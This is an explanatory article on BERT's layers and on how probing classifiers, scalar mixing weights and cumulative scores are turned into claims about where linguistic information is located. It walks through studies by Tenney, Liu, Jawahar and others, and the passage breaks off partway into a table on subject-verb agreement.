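# What BERT's Layers Encode, and What Layer-by-Layer Explanations Miss

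## What is a layer of BERT, and what is a probe?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. It turns each word or part of a word in a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of 12 or 24 layers of the same design. A small output component can then use the final vectors to fill in a missing word, classify a sentence as positive or negative, or find the answer to a question in a passage. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported the best results then known on eleven language tasks.

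No programmer specified what each layer should do, so researchers have tried to work it out afterwards, often with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the vector that one layer produces for it. Many claims about what each layer does are based on probe scores. In the best-known example, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) places part of speech, parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference in that order, from the lower layers to the higher.

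Researchers study BERT this way because Devlin and colleagues released its code and trained parameters, which lets anyone record every vector inside it. BERT was also trained on plain text, so researchers have to test what it has learned about grammar and meaning. It is still a standard model to study, even alongside far larger ones, because they share its basic design and can be probed the same way. For example, *LPASS* (2025), a study of language models that detect software vulnerabilities, describes a probe after each layer as the typical arrangement.

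### From a sentence to a prediction

In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined how BERT chooses between "is" and "are" in sentences like "The farmer that the parents love is tall", with the verb replaced by a special mask token. The right verb depends on "farmer", but the plural noun "parents" is closer to the mask.

BERT's tokeniser first cuts the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words stay whole, while a rarer word such as "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". The tokeniser also adds a classification token at the start and a separator token at the end. Including the full stop, the example has eleven tokens, of which "farmer" is the third and the mask is the eighth.

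BERT adds up three learned vectors for each token: one for the word piece, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text segment. These sums are layer 0. The layer 0 vector for "love" contains nothing about the words around it, so it cannot reflect whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

In BERT-base, the smaller version, each vector has 768 entries. Layer 1 takes in eleven such vectors and outputs eleven new ones of the same length, which layer 2 takes in, and so on up to layer 12. A layer's output vector at one token position is called the hidden state at that layer and position. After the last layer, an output component takes the final hidden state at the mask position and assigns a probability to every piece in the vocabulary. BERT gets the agreement right if it gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Since the layer-0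 vector at position eight represents only a mask token in eighth place, any information about "farmer" that affects the prediction must reach that position somewhere in the twelve layers.

### Inside one layer

Each layer has two sub-layers, self-attention followed by a feed-forward network. This design comes from the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Devlin and colleagues kept the design almost unchanged in BERT.

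Let $X$ be the matrix of hidden states from the layer below, with one row per token. An attention head, the component that moves information between positions, multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to get "queries", "keys" and "values", and combines them:

$$Q = XW^Q,\quad K = XW^K,\quad V = XW^V$$

$$\text{head} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Row $i$ of $QK^\top$ holds a score for position $i$ against every position in the sequence. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query vector, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is the average of all positions' value vectors, weighted by row $i$. If a head puts most of the mask position's weight on "farmer", its output at the mask is mostly a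 transformed copy of the "farmer" vector. BERT is called "bidirectional" because its heads can place weight on positions to the left and right, while OpenAI's GPT models restrict each position to itself and the positions before it.

BERT-base has 12 heads in each layer, and each produces vectors of 64 entries. The layer joins them end to end into vectors of 768 and multiplies by one more learned matrix, $W^O$. The rest of the layer follows:

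$$M = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1,\dots,\text{head}_{12})\,W^O$$

$$U = \text{LayerNorm}(X + M)$$

$$Y = \text{LayerNorm}(U + \text{FFN}(U))$$

$$\text{FFN}(u) = \text{GELU}(uW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

$Y$ is the layer's output and the next layer's $X$. The feed-forward network, FFN, expands each vector from 768 entries to 3,072, applies GELU (a smooth function that damps negative values and lets large positive ones through), and shrinks the result back to 768. Layer normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers in a steady range, works on one vector $x$ at a time:

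$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x - \text{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[x] + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\text{E}[x]$ and $\text{Var}[x]$ are the mean and variance of the vector's own entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The terms "$X\,+$" and "$U\,+$" are skip connections, which add a sub-layer's input to its output. *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) explains that they were originally used to give the training signal a direct path through a deep network. They also let a hidden state pass through a layer largely unchanged when attention and the feed-forward network contribute little. Lu and colleagues describe the skip connection as a copy of the input that the layer combines with the attention output. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) notes that BERT normalises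 after the addition, while some other Transformers normalise before the sub-layer. BERT therefore rescales the carried vector twice in every layer, so the copy is not exact.

Multiplying the attention weights by $V$ is the only one of these operations that mixes token positions. All the others, including the projections, the skip connections, the normalisation and the feed-forward network, treat each position separately and apply the same parameters to all of them. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) likewise describes tokens as interacting in the attention layer but not in the feed-forward one. In the example, the singular number of "farmer" can therefore affect the verb only if an attention head in at least one layer carries it out of position three. A single head can carry it straight to the mask, because attention links any two positions in one step.

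BERT comes in two sizes with the same structure.

| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Entries in a hidden state | 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 16 |
| Inner width of the feed-forward network | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Parameters | 110 million | 340 million |

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and freezing

The matrices above get their values from pre-training. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of English, 800 million from a collection of books and 2.5 billion from Wikipedia, without grammatical labels. In each sequence, the procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces a picked token with the mask token 80% of the time, replaces it with a random token 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. BERT then assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each picked position, and training adjusts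 the parameters to make the original tokens more probable.

The 80/10/10 split matters for later probing because it means that an unmasked word in the input may be wrong, or may be one that BERT has to predict. Devlin and colleagues argue that this forces the network to keep a context-dependent vector for every token, including unmasked ones. BERT was also pre-trained to predict, from the final hidden state of the classification token, whether the second of two text segments really followed the first, which it did in half of the cases.

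Most users fine-tune BERT, which means adding one output layer for the new task and continuing to train all the parameters on labelled examples. The alternative is to freeze BERT, holding its parameters fixed and feeding its hidden states to a separate model. Devlin and colleagues compared the two on named-entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organisations. Fine-tuned BERT-base reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.4 on development data. Frozen hidden states from the last four layers, joined together, gave 96.1, while the second-to-last layer alone gave 95.6 and the last layer alone gave 94.9. The frozen vectors evidently contained most of the information the task needs, and the last layer was not the best source of it. However, the separate model in this comparison was a recurrent network, which can itself combine information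 across words and is far more powerful than most probes.

Probing requires keeping BERT's weights frozen. Tenney and colleagues explain that if the encoder can still change, it may rearrange its representations to suit the probing task, and the probe's score would then reflect this new training as well as the original training.

### Training a probe on layer 6

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Working on image classifiers, they compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and required that the measurement never influence the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general form. A model $f$ produces a representation $f_l(x)$ of the input $x$ at layer $l$, and a probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$, which the model may never have had to predict.

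In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained such probes on every layer of BERT. The procedure for part of speech at layer 6 of BERT-base is as follows.

1. Take sentences in which every word already has a part-of-speech tag. Liu and colleagues used two collections, the Penn Treebank and the English Web Treebank.
2. Run each sentence through frozen BERT and keep the layer-6 hidden state $h$ for each word. Where a word has several pieces, keep the state of its last piece.
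3. Train a linear classifier, $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, to give the correct tag a high probability. Only $W$ and $b$ change. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes over the training data and stopped earlier if the results no longer improved.
4. Count how often the classifier's top choice is correct on sentences that it did not train on.

The layer-6 probe tagged 96.95% of words correctly on the Penn Treebank and 95.15% on the English Web Treebank. The same kind of probe on layer 0 scored 89.99% and 86.77%, so about nine in ten Penn Treebank tags can be predicted from the word alone. The first six layers cut the error rate on that collection from about 10% to about 3%. The tags they correct include cases like "love", where the tag depends on the sentence. The best dedicated tagger without pre-training scored 97.96%.

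Liu and colleagues chose a linear probe because its limited capacity restricts it to information that is easy to extract. A stronger probe can score very differently on the same vectors. When they tested how well probes could detect grammatical errors from the hidden states of ELMo, a model slightly older than BERT, the linear probe scored 29.37 and a probe with one extra layer of its own scored 47.45. As Belinkov points out, a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model.

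### What "layer 6 encodes part of speech" can mean

Liu and colleagues conclude that vectors encode a piece of linguistic information if a simple model can predict it from the vectors alone. A score well above a sensible baseline at layer 6 is direct evidence that the property is decodable there. It does not show that layer 6 computed the property or that BERT relies on it from that layer on, though readers easily take "encodes" to mean one or the other.

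Whether layer 6 computed the property depends on what changed between its input and its output. The Penn Treebank scores show that a probe can decode a property from a layer that did little to compute it. Layer 6 has the highest score of any layer in BERT-base, but it gains only 0.27 points over layer 5, which scores 96.68%, and layer 2 already scores 95.76%. Almost everything the probe reads at layer 6 was readable at earlier layers, and the skip connections alone could have carried much of it up.

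Alain and Bengio point out that, by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it. In their account, deeper layers only make existing information easier for a linear classifier to use. For BERT, the theorem applies to all the positions of a layer taken together. A single position can gain information, because attention brings it in from the others. Saying that layer 6 computed a word's part of speech therefore means that the layer made it readable at that word's position, either by bringing in context or by rearranging what was already there.

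Belinkov stresses that a probe's success cannot show whether the model uses the property in its predictions, because the probe and the model are trained separately. To test this in the farmer sentence, a researcher could alter the layer-6 hidden state at "farmer" so that it reads as plural, run the remaining layers, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" at the mask. A shift towards "are" would show that BERT uses the noun's number from that point. If the probabilities didn't change, the number would be decodable there but not used, at least for this prediction. BERT may also use information that a linear probe cannot read, and Tenney and colleagues warn that a pattern may be present even when their probe does not find it.

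## How are probe scores turned into claims about layers?

A probe on layer 6 gives one score for one property. To claim that BERT handles syntax at lower layers than coreference, researchers have to reduce each property's scores from 13 or 25 layers (counting layer 0) to a single depth, then compare the depths. They can calculate this depth in several ways, which can give quite different results for the same property.

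To illustrate the differences, suppose that a model has four layers above its word embeddings and that probes for some property score between 0 and 1. The numbers in this example are made up.

### One probe per layer

The simplest procedure is to train a separate probe on each layer, test them all on the same held-out data and report the layer with the highest score. For example, if probes for a hypothetical task score 0.70, 0.78, 0.81, 0.83 and 0.80 on layers 0 to 4, the best layer is layer 3.

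Liu and colleagues did this for 17 tasks, some of which concern pairs of words. For a pair, their probe receives both words' vectors and the entry-by-entry product of the vectors, because a linear probe cannot compute that product itself.

The best layer may score only slightly higher than the others. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, point out that Jawahar and colleagues' scores on a verb-tense task vary by at most 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11. Retraining a probe from a different random start could change which layer scores highest. The comparison may also depend on a small part of the data. de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained part-of-speech probes on all 13 layers of a Dutch BERT and all 13 of a multilingual one. All 26 probes were right on the same 85% of the test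 words, so every difference between layers came from the remaining 1,720 words.

Some researchers average over the layers instead of picking one. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports the best layer together with a "center of mass", which weights each layer's number $\ell$ by the accuracy $a_\ell$ of its probe:

$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} a_\ell}$$

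This gives 2.06 for the invented task. Five equal scores would give 2.00, so the result hardly reflects the peak at layer 3. The average weights each layer by its full accuracy, including the part that a probe could get from the word alone or by guessing, which pulls the result towards the middle of the model.

Tenney and colleagues see two problems with single-layer probes. The information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, and a model may discard information at a higher layer that it held at a lower one. Results from Liu and colleagues support the first point. For Transformer models, a weighted mix of all layers beat the best single layer on most tasks.

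### Edge probing: one format for many tasks

Comparing tasks is harder than comparing layers. Part-of-speech tagging labels one word, while coreference resolution decides whether two phrases, each perhaps several words long, refer to the same thing. If each task had its own kind of probe, a difference in depth between tasks might come from the probes. Tenney, Xia and colleagues therefore put eight tasks into one format, called edge probing, in *What do you learn from context?* (2019). Each example has a sentence, one or two spans (unbroken stretches of tokens) and a label. The label describes either the single span or the relation between the two, which the method treats as an edge in a graph.

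Six of the eight tasks fit the sentence "Mary pushed John, and he fell":

| Task | First span | Second span | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | pushed | none | verb |
| Constituents (phrases) | pushed John | none | verb phrase |
| Dependencies (grammatical relations) | Mary | pushed | subject |
| Entities | Mary | none | person |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | pushed | Mary | agent |
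| Coreference | John | he | true |

The other two tasks are relation classification (with labels such as cause-effect) and semantic proto-roles (finer properties, such as whether a participant was aware of the event).

The spans come from existing annotations, so the probe only has to label them. A full parser also has to find the spans, so Tenney, Xia and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with a parser's. For coreference, their main corpus marked only spans that refer to the same thing as another span, and they added all the other pairs of marked spans as negative examples.

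The probe has the same design for every task:

1. Frozen BERT processes the whole sentence, but the probe receives only the vectors $e_i$ of tokens inside the spans.
2. A learned projection shrinks each vector to 256 entries. The two spans have separate projections, because the useful information in a verb may differ from the useful information in its subject.
3. The probe averages the projected vectors within each span, using learned weights $\alpha_i$, to get one vector $r$ per span.
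4. A small two-layer network takes the span vectors and gives each possible label its own probability, so a pair of spans can have several labels at once.

In symbols, for spans $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$r^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in s_k} \alpha_i^{(k)}\left(A^{(k)}e_i + b^{(k)}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2$$

$$P(\text{label}) = \sigma\!\left(W\,\text{MLP}([r^{(1)}, r^{(2)}]) + b\right)$$

Here MLP is the small network, and $\sigma$ maps each output to a value between 0 and 1. The score is an F1 computed over all label decisions pooled.

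The restriction in step 1 determines what a good score can mean. The probe must label "Mary" as the agent of "pushed" using only the vectors for those two words. It has no access to the word order or to "John", so any further information it uses about the sentence must be information that BERT put in the two vectors. A probe with access to the whole sentence might work out the answer by itself.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues measured how much a probe can learn from neighbouring words. They compared a probe on the full ELMo model with one on ELMo's context-free word vectors, then let the second probe also read one token on either side of each word. This closed 72% of the gap between the two, averaged over the tasks, and two tokens on either side closed 79%. Restricting a probe to spans therefore removes a large source of false credit, but not all of it, since a probe for a long phrase can still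 combine the words inside that phrase.

### Scalar mixing and the centre of gravity

An edge probe needs one vector per token, but BERT-base provides 13. Tenney, Xia and colleagues tried two ways of producing a single vector. Joining the last layer's vector to the layer-0 vector gave BERT-base an average F1 of 84.8 across the tasks, while a learned weighted sum of all layers gave 86.3. For BERT-large, the scores were 84.2 and 87.3. They attribute the gain to the intermediate layers, which hold the most relevant information.

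The weighted sum comes from the ELMo paper, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), *Deep contextualized word representations*, where its purpose was to improve performance. For token $i$ on a given task, the mixed vector is

$$\text{mix}_i = \gamma\left(s_0\,h_i^{(0)} + s_1\,h_i^{(1)} + \dots + s_L\,h_i^{(L)}\right), \qquad s_\ell = \frac{e^{w_\ell}}{e^{w_0} + e^{w_1} + \dots + e^{w_L}}$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$. Training adjusts the numbers $w_\ell$ along with the rest of the probe. The softmax on the right turns them into the mixing weights $s_\ell$, and $\gamma$ scales the whole vector. This adds only 14 parameters for BERT-base and 26 for BERT-large.

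Tenney and colleagues turned the weights into a measurement. They read a higher weight as evidence that the layer contains more information related to the task, and summarise the weights by their centre of gravity:

$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

Suppose that the probe for the invented task learns weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25 for layers 0 to 4. The centre of gravity is then

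$$0(0.05) + 1(0.10) + 2(0.20) + 3(0.40) + 4(0.25) = 2.7$$

The centre is an average, so it can hide how the weight is spread across layers. If nearly all the weight were split evenly between layers 0 and 4, the centre would be layer 2, which has almost no weight. de Vries and colleagues note that the centre matches the peak only when the weights roughly follow a normal curve. Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because layers have an order but no fixed spacing.

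Equal weights on all layers give a centre in the middle of the model too, so Tenney and colleagues also measure how concentrated the weights are. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, $K(s) = \sum_\ell s_\ell \ln\left((L+1)\,s_\ell\right)$, which is zero when all weights are equal. The invented weights give about 0.19, against a maximum of 1.61 if one of the five layers had all the weight. The weights behind the centre of 2.7 are therefore spread broadly, with a mild peak.

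### Cumulative scoring and the expected layer

Mixing weights cannot show at which depth a probe first gets an example right, because they are parameters of the probe and do not refer to particular examples. For that, Tenney and colleagues train a series of probes. The first uses only layer 0. The next mixes layers 0 and 1, the one after that mixes layers 0 to 2, and so on until the last has every layer. Each is trained afresh with its own mixing weights. If $C_\ell$ is the score of the probe that mixes layers 0 to $\ell$, the differential score of layer $\ell$ is the improvement when that layer joins the mix:

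$$\Delta_\ell = C_\ell - C_{\ell-1}$$

The expected layer averages the layer numbers, weighted by these improvements:

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{1\,\Delta_1 + 2\,\Delta_2 + \dots + L\,\Delta_L}{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L}$$

Let the cumulative scores for the invented task be 0.70, 0.80, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.85. The improvements at layers 1 to 4 are 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 and 0, which gives

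$$\frac{1(0.10) + 2(0.04) + 3(0.01) + 4(0)}{0.10 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0} = \frac{0.21}{0.15} = 1.4$$

If the score is plain accuracy on 1,000 examples, and no example goes from right to wrong as layers are added, the probes get 700 examples right from layer 0 alone, another 100 once layer 1 is added, 40 more with layer 2 and 10 more with layer 3. They never get the other 150 right. The expected layer is the average layer at which the probes first get the 150 examples gained from layers 1 to 3 right. It leaves out the 700 examples they got right from layer 0 and the 150 they never get right.

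Real data do not quite meet these conditions. F1 is not an average over examples, so Tenney and colleagues call the result a "pseudo" expectation. Examples can also switch from wrong to right or from right to wrong. De Vries and colleagues point out that a probe's mistakes may change between layers even if its overall score stays the same.

### Why the answers differ

The same invented task now has four depths.

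| Summary | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 3 | Where a probe restricted to one layer does best |
| Accuracy-weighted centre of mass | 2.06 | The average depth of the single-layer accuracies |
| Mixing-weight centre of gravity | 2.7 | Which layers a probe draws on when it has all of them |
| Expected layer | 1.4 | How soon the examples that need context become solvable |

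The two measures that Tenney and colleagues use, the centre of gravity and the expected layer, differ by 1.3 layers. Layer 3 has the largest mixing weight, 0.40, but adds only 0.01 to the cumulative score. This can happen if layer 3 holds nearly everything that layers 1 and 2 held, in a form that is easier for the probe to use. A probe with access to all the layers then weights layer 3 most heavily. Cumulative scoring counts only what layer 3 adds to the earlier layers, so information that several layers share is attributed to the lowest of them. Adding the layers from the top down would attribute it to the highest.

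The two measures also come from different data, with mixing weights learned from training examples and cumulative scores computed on examples held out from training. De Vries and colleagues caution that the weights may therefore misstate how much each layer matters on new text.

In BERT-large, Tenney and colleagues found a similar gap. When the weights were concentrated, the largest ones tended to fall on or just after the last layer that improved the cumulative score, as at layer 3 in the invented task. A comparison of two tasks should therefore use the same measure for both. An expected layer of 1.4 for one task and a centre of gravity of 2.7 for another would not show which task comes first.

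### Reading a weight as an amount of information

*A Matter of Framing* (2020) treats the probe's layer weights as a probability distribution because the softmax makes them sum to one. On this reading, the probe is more likely to use a layer with a higher weight. Using the weights to infer how much information a layer contains requires several assumptions.

One assumption is that the vectors have similar lengths, or norms, at every layer. A layer's contribution to the sum is its weight times its vector, so a layer with short vectors needs a larger weight to contribute the same amount. If every layer-0 vector in the invented model were a tenth as long and nothing else changed, the probe could produce exactly the same mixed vectors by raising the layer-0 weight from 0.05 to about 0.34, lowering the other weights in proportion and increasing $\gamma$. The centre of gravity would drop from 2.7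 to about 1.9, although the layers would contain the same information and the probe would make the same predictions.

An earlier study had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet, a relative of BERT, relies heavily on its input embeddings for coreference. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) found that these embeddings have far smaller norms than the vectors of the other layers, so the large weight may only compensate for that difference. BERT's norms are much more even across layers, which makes its weights safer to interpret, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences might affect the conclusions.

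One simple correction is to normalise every layer before mixing, which Peters and colleagues had already found helpful in some cases. Another is to multiply each learned weight by the norm of its layer's vectors, as *AV-SUPERB* (2023) does for models of sound and video. In the example above, that would restore the original proportions.

Neither correction helps when layers are redundant. If layers 3 and 4 of the invented model produced identical vectors, the probe could divide their combined weight of 0.65 between them in any way without changing its predictions. The centre of gravity could fall anywhere from 2.45 to 3.1. BERT's neighbouring layers are partly redundant because skip connections carry much of each vector into the next layer.

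de Vries and colleagues observed that the learned weights form smooth curves over the layers, even though the probe has no information about the order of the layers, and took this as a sign that the weights track gradual changes in the vectors. That is reasonable, but overlap would also produce smooth curves. Training pushes the weights of two nearly identical layers in nearly the same direction, however much either layer adds.

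The ELMo results suggest that probes with quite different layer weights can get nearly the same score. Peters and colleagues sometimes added a penalty that pulls the weights towards a plain average of the layers. On three tasks, making the penalty a thousand times stronger lowered the score by 0.2 points. ELMo has only three layers to mix, so the same may not be true of BERT.

Speech researchers have compared the weights with the scores of single layers. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) normalised every layer first and still found that the weights did not follow single-layer performance on any task except speech enhancement. It recommends testing each layer separately. The weights still describe layers in combination, but the mismatch counts against treating a weight as a score for one layer. Fayyaz and colleagues also went back to separate probes. They computed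 a centre of gravity from each layer's own score, adjusted for how hard the property is to extract.

Scalar mixing also uses the same weights for every sentence. Niu and colleagues object that this hides variation between sentences. If half the examples depended on layer 1 and half on layer 4, the weights would show only a blend of the two. *A Matter of Framing* relaxes a related restriction by learning separate weights for the two spans, since a probe may need different information from each.

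### Why a score can fall when a layer is added

A single-layer probe on layer 4 has no access to layer 3, so its score falls if layer 4 has lost the property or made it harder to read. de Vries and colleagues suggest that this happens near the top of BERT because the final vectors have to map back to particular word pieces, and so keep less of the more general information. They also found layers where the single-layer score fell while the cumulative score rose. Such a layer adds new information but loses some that an earlier layer held, and the cumulative probe can use both.

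A fall in the cumulative score needs a different explanation, because the larger mix contains every earlier layer. In principle, the probe could give the new layer a weight close to zero and do as well as before. Tenney and colleagues still saw drops, especially at the last one or two layers, and attributed them to overfitting, in which the probe learns patterns from the added layer that help on the training examples but not on new ones. Chance differences between training runs can also lower the score.

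Liu and colleagues found that, in the recurrent versions of ELMo, the first recurrent layer alone beat a mix of all the layers on most tasks, even though the mix included that layer. Niu and colleagues conclude that a cumulative score reflects both the information in the layers and the probe's ability to generalise, and that the two are hard to separate.

Even a small drop in score can distort the expected layer, because a negative improvement at a high layer is multiplied by a large layer number in the sum. If the last cumulative score in the invented task were 0.83 instead of 0.85, the improvement at layer 4 would be −0.02, and the expected layer would fall from 1.4 to 1.0, even though the first three layers contributed as much as before.

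## What have probes found in each layer of BERT?

The claim that BERT processes grammar in its middle layers and meaning near the top dates from 2019, the year after BERT's release. Tenney and colleagues based their version on edge probes, which label words and phrases. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) based its version on probes that label whole sentences. Other researchers looked for complete parse trees in the hidden states. All of them could decode a good deal of grammar from BERT, but which layers they found it in depends on the test.

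### Eight tasks in one format

Tenney and colleagues ran their eight edge-probing tasks on both sizes of BERT and reported mainly on the 24-layer BERT-large. Part of speech appeared at the lowest layers, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The mixing-weight centre of gravity and the expected layer both gave this order. Their summary also places entities between dependencies and semantic roles, although the results for entities are less clear. Many entity examples became solvable at layer 1, the rest were spread over a long tail of later layers, and the mixing weights only weakly favoured the higher layers.

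This order reflects depth rather than accuracy. Using a mix of all of BERT-large's layers, the probes of Tenney, Xia and colleagues reached F1 scores of about 97 for part of speech, 96 for entities, 95 for dependencies, 92 for semantic roles, 91 for coreference, 87 for constituents and 86 for semantic proto-roles. Coreference comes last in the order, but the probes scored higher on it than on constituents, which come second.

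Probes can reach some of this accuracy without context, as Liu and colleagues' layer-0 scores showed for part of speech. Across the four models that Tenney, Xia and colleagues compared, context helped much more on syntactic tasks than on semantic ones. The expected layer counts only the improvement over layer 0, so it describes a smaller share of the total score for a semantic task than for a syntactic one.

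For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large. Niu and colleagues point out that the largest single gain fell within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. Coreference therefore also improves early, and its expected layer is high because its remaining gains continue into higher layers than those for part of speech.

Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many answers from shallow statistics. In one of their examples, "he saw the hurt man, but he went around him", the probe with only layer 0 already linked "him" to "the hurt man" and the second "he" to the first, although layer 0 contains no context. It misclassified pairs that do not refer to the same person, and probes with more layers corrected those errors in several stages.

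The mixing weights were concentrated much higher, in layers 9 to 20. In BERT-base they were at about the same relative depth, which would be roughly layers 5 to 10 of 12. The cumulative scores alone would suggest that most of the processing happens in the first third of the network, while the weights suggest the middle and upper parts. The two measures can differ like this without contradicting each other, as they did for the invented task.

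Some tasks had no clear location on either measure. For relation classification and semantic proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to equal and the probes improved gradually over nearly all the layers, whereas syntactic tasks had sharper peaks. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT represents these semantic properties poorly or whether they are harder to localise in any model.

Not all language models show this order. In ELMo, the first of the two recurrent layers was the most informative for every task, and the weights for coreference were only weakly concentrated. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) confirmed the BERT measurements for seven of the tasks on BERT-base, but showed that the order of the tasks changes with the distance between the words in the test examples.

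### Labels that change within one sentence

The pipeline order is an average over thousands of examples. To see what happens in single sentences, Tenney and colleagues compared the predictions that the cumulative probes for BERT-base made for the same words as layers were added.

In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", "toronto" is a sports team, but probes on the early layers labelled it as a place. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probes had identified "toronto" as the thing being "smoked". The entity label then changed from place to organisation over layers 3 to 7. This reverses the average order, in which entities come before semantic roles.

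Tenney and colleagues interpret this as BERT using the role of "toronto" to correct its entity type. The timing is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't establish it. The entity and role probes are separate classifiers that don't receive each other's output. Words such as "playoffs" and "hits" could have shifted the entity label regardless of what BERT had represented about the role. Showing that one change caused the other would require altering the role information inside BERT and checking whether the entity label still changed.

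Other sentences followed the average order more closely. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "china today" is the name of a broadcaster, but "today" by itself looks like a date. The part-of-speech label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The probes began to favour the broadcaster as the one doing the blacking out only in layers 6 to 9. In "he would not stop to help him either", the probes labelled "to help him" as a purpose in layers 5 to 7, and at layer 8 they labelled "he" and "him" as different people.

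Tenney and colleagues selected these examples by hand. They say BERT often departs from the average order, but their analysis of single sentences is qualitative, and they don't report how frequently this happens.

### Ten tasks on whole sentences

Jawahar and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base for ten tasks from SentEval, a standard set of tests for sentence vectors. Each probe received one vector per sentence, the hidden state of the classification token. They ran the same tests on an untrained BERT with random weights, because even a random network passes on a lot of information about its input.

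For each task, the table gives the best layer, the percentage correct there, how far that exceeds the untrained network's score at the same layer, and the percentage correct at layer 12. The three groups are the ones Jawahar and colleagues use.

| Task | Group | Best layer | Score | Lead over untrained BERT | Score at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 3.9 | 69.5 |
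| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the parse tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 13.0 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 39.5 | 76.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped or not | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 37.1 | 86.4 |
| Tense of the main clause | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 28.0 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 21.9 | 84.0 |
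| Number of the direct object | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 21.1 | 78.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced at random or not | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 15.3 | 65.2 |
| Two joined clauses swapped or not | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 28.9 | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes surface information in its bottom layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. The surface tasks do peak lowest, at layers 3 and 4. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, but so do four of the five semantic tasks. Only the fifth, the random-replacement task, peaks at the top. When Niu and colleagues re-analysed the scores, they found only a weak ordering between the syntactic and semantic tasks.

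The sentence-length results show why it is useful to compare BERT with an untrained network. The probe scores 96.2 at layer 3 of BERT, but it also scores 92.3 at the same layer with random weights, so most of the score doesn't depend on training. From layer 6 upwards the untrained network does better, and by layer 12 it leads by 21.4 points. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes BERT store more complex information and less about simple features such as sentence length.

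Using the classification token also affects what these profiles mean. At layer 1, the probe for which word a sentence contains scored only 24.9, probably because attention had not yet gathered much information about the words into that token. Layer 1 cannot have lost the words, since part-of-speech probes already do well on the individual word positions at layer 0. The rise to 69.8 at layer 4 would then show information arriving at one position, and a probe that read all the positions could have a very different profile. The same may be true of the word-swap task, which starts at 50.3, almost exactly the untrained score, and reaches 81.4 by layer 5.

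### Agreement over a distance

Jawahar and colleagues ran another test at a single position, on subject-verb agreement. They masked the verb, took the hidden state at the mask from each layer, and trained a probe to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. They sorted the test sentences by how many attractors they contained. An attractor is a noun between the subject and its verb that differs from the subject in grammatical number, like "parents" in the farmer sentence.

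The table gives the percentage of correct predictions at selected layers.

| Attractors | Average distance from subject to verb | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
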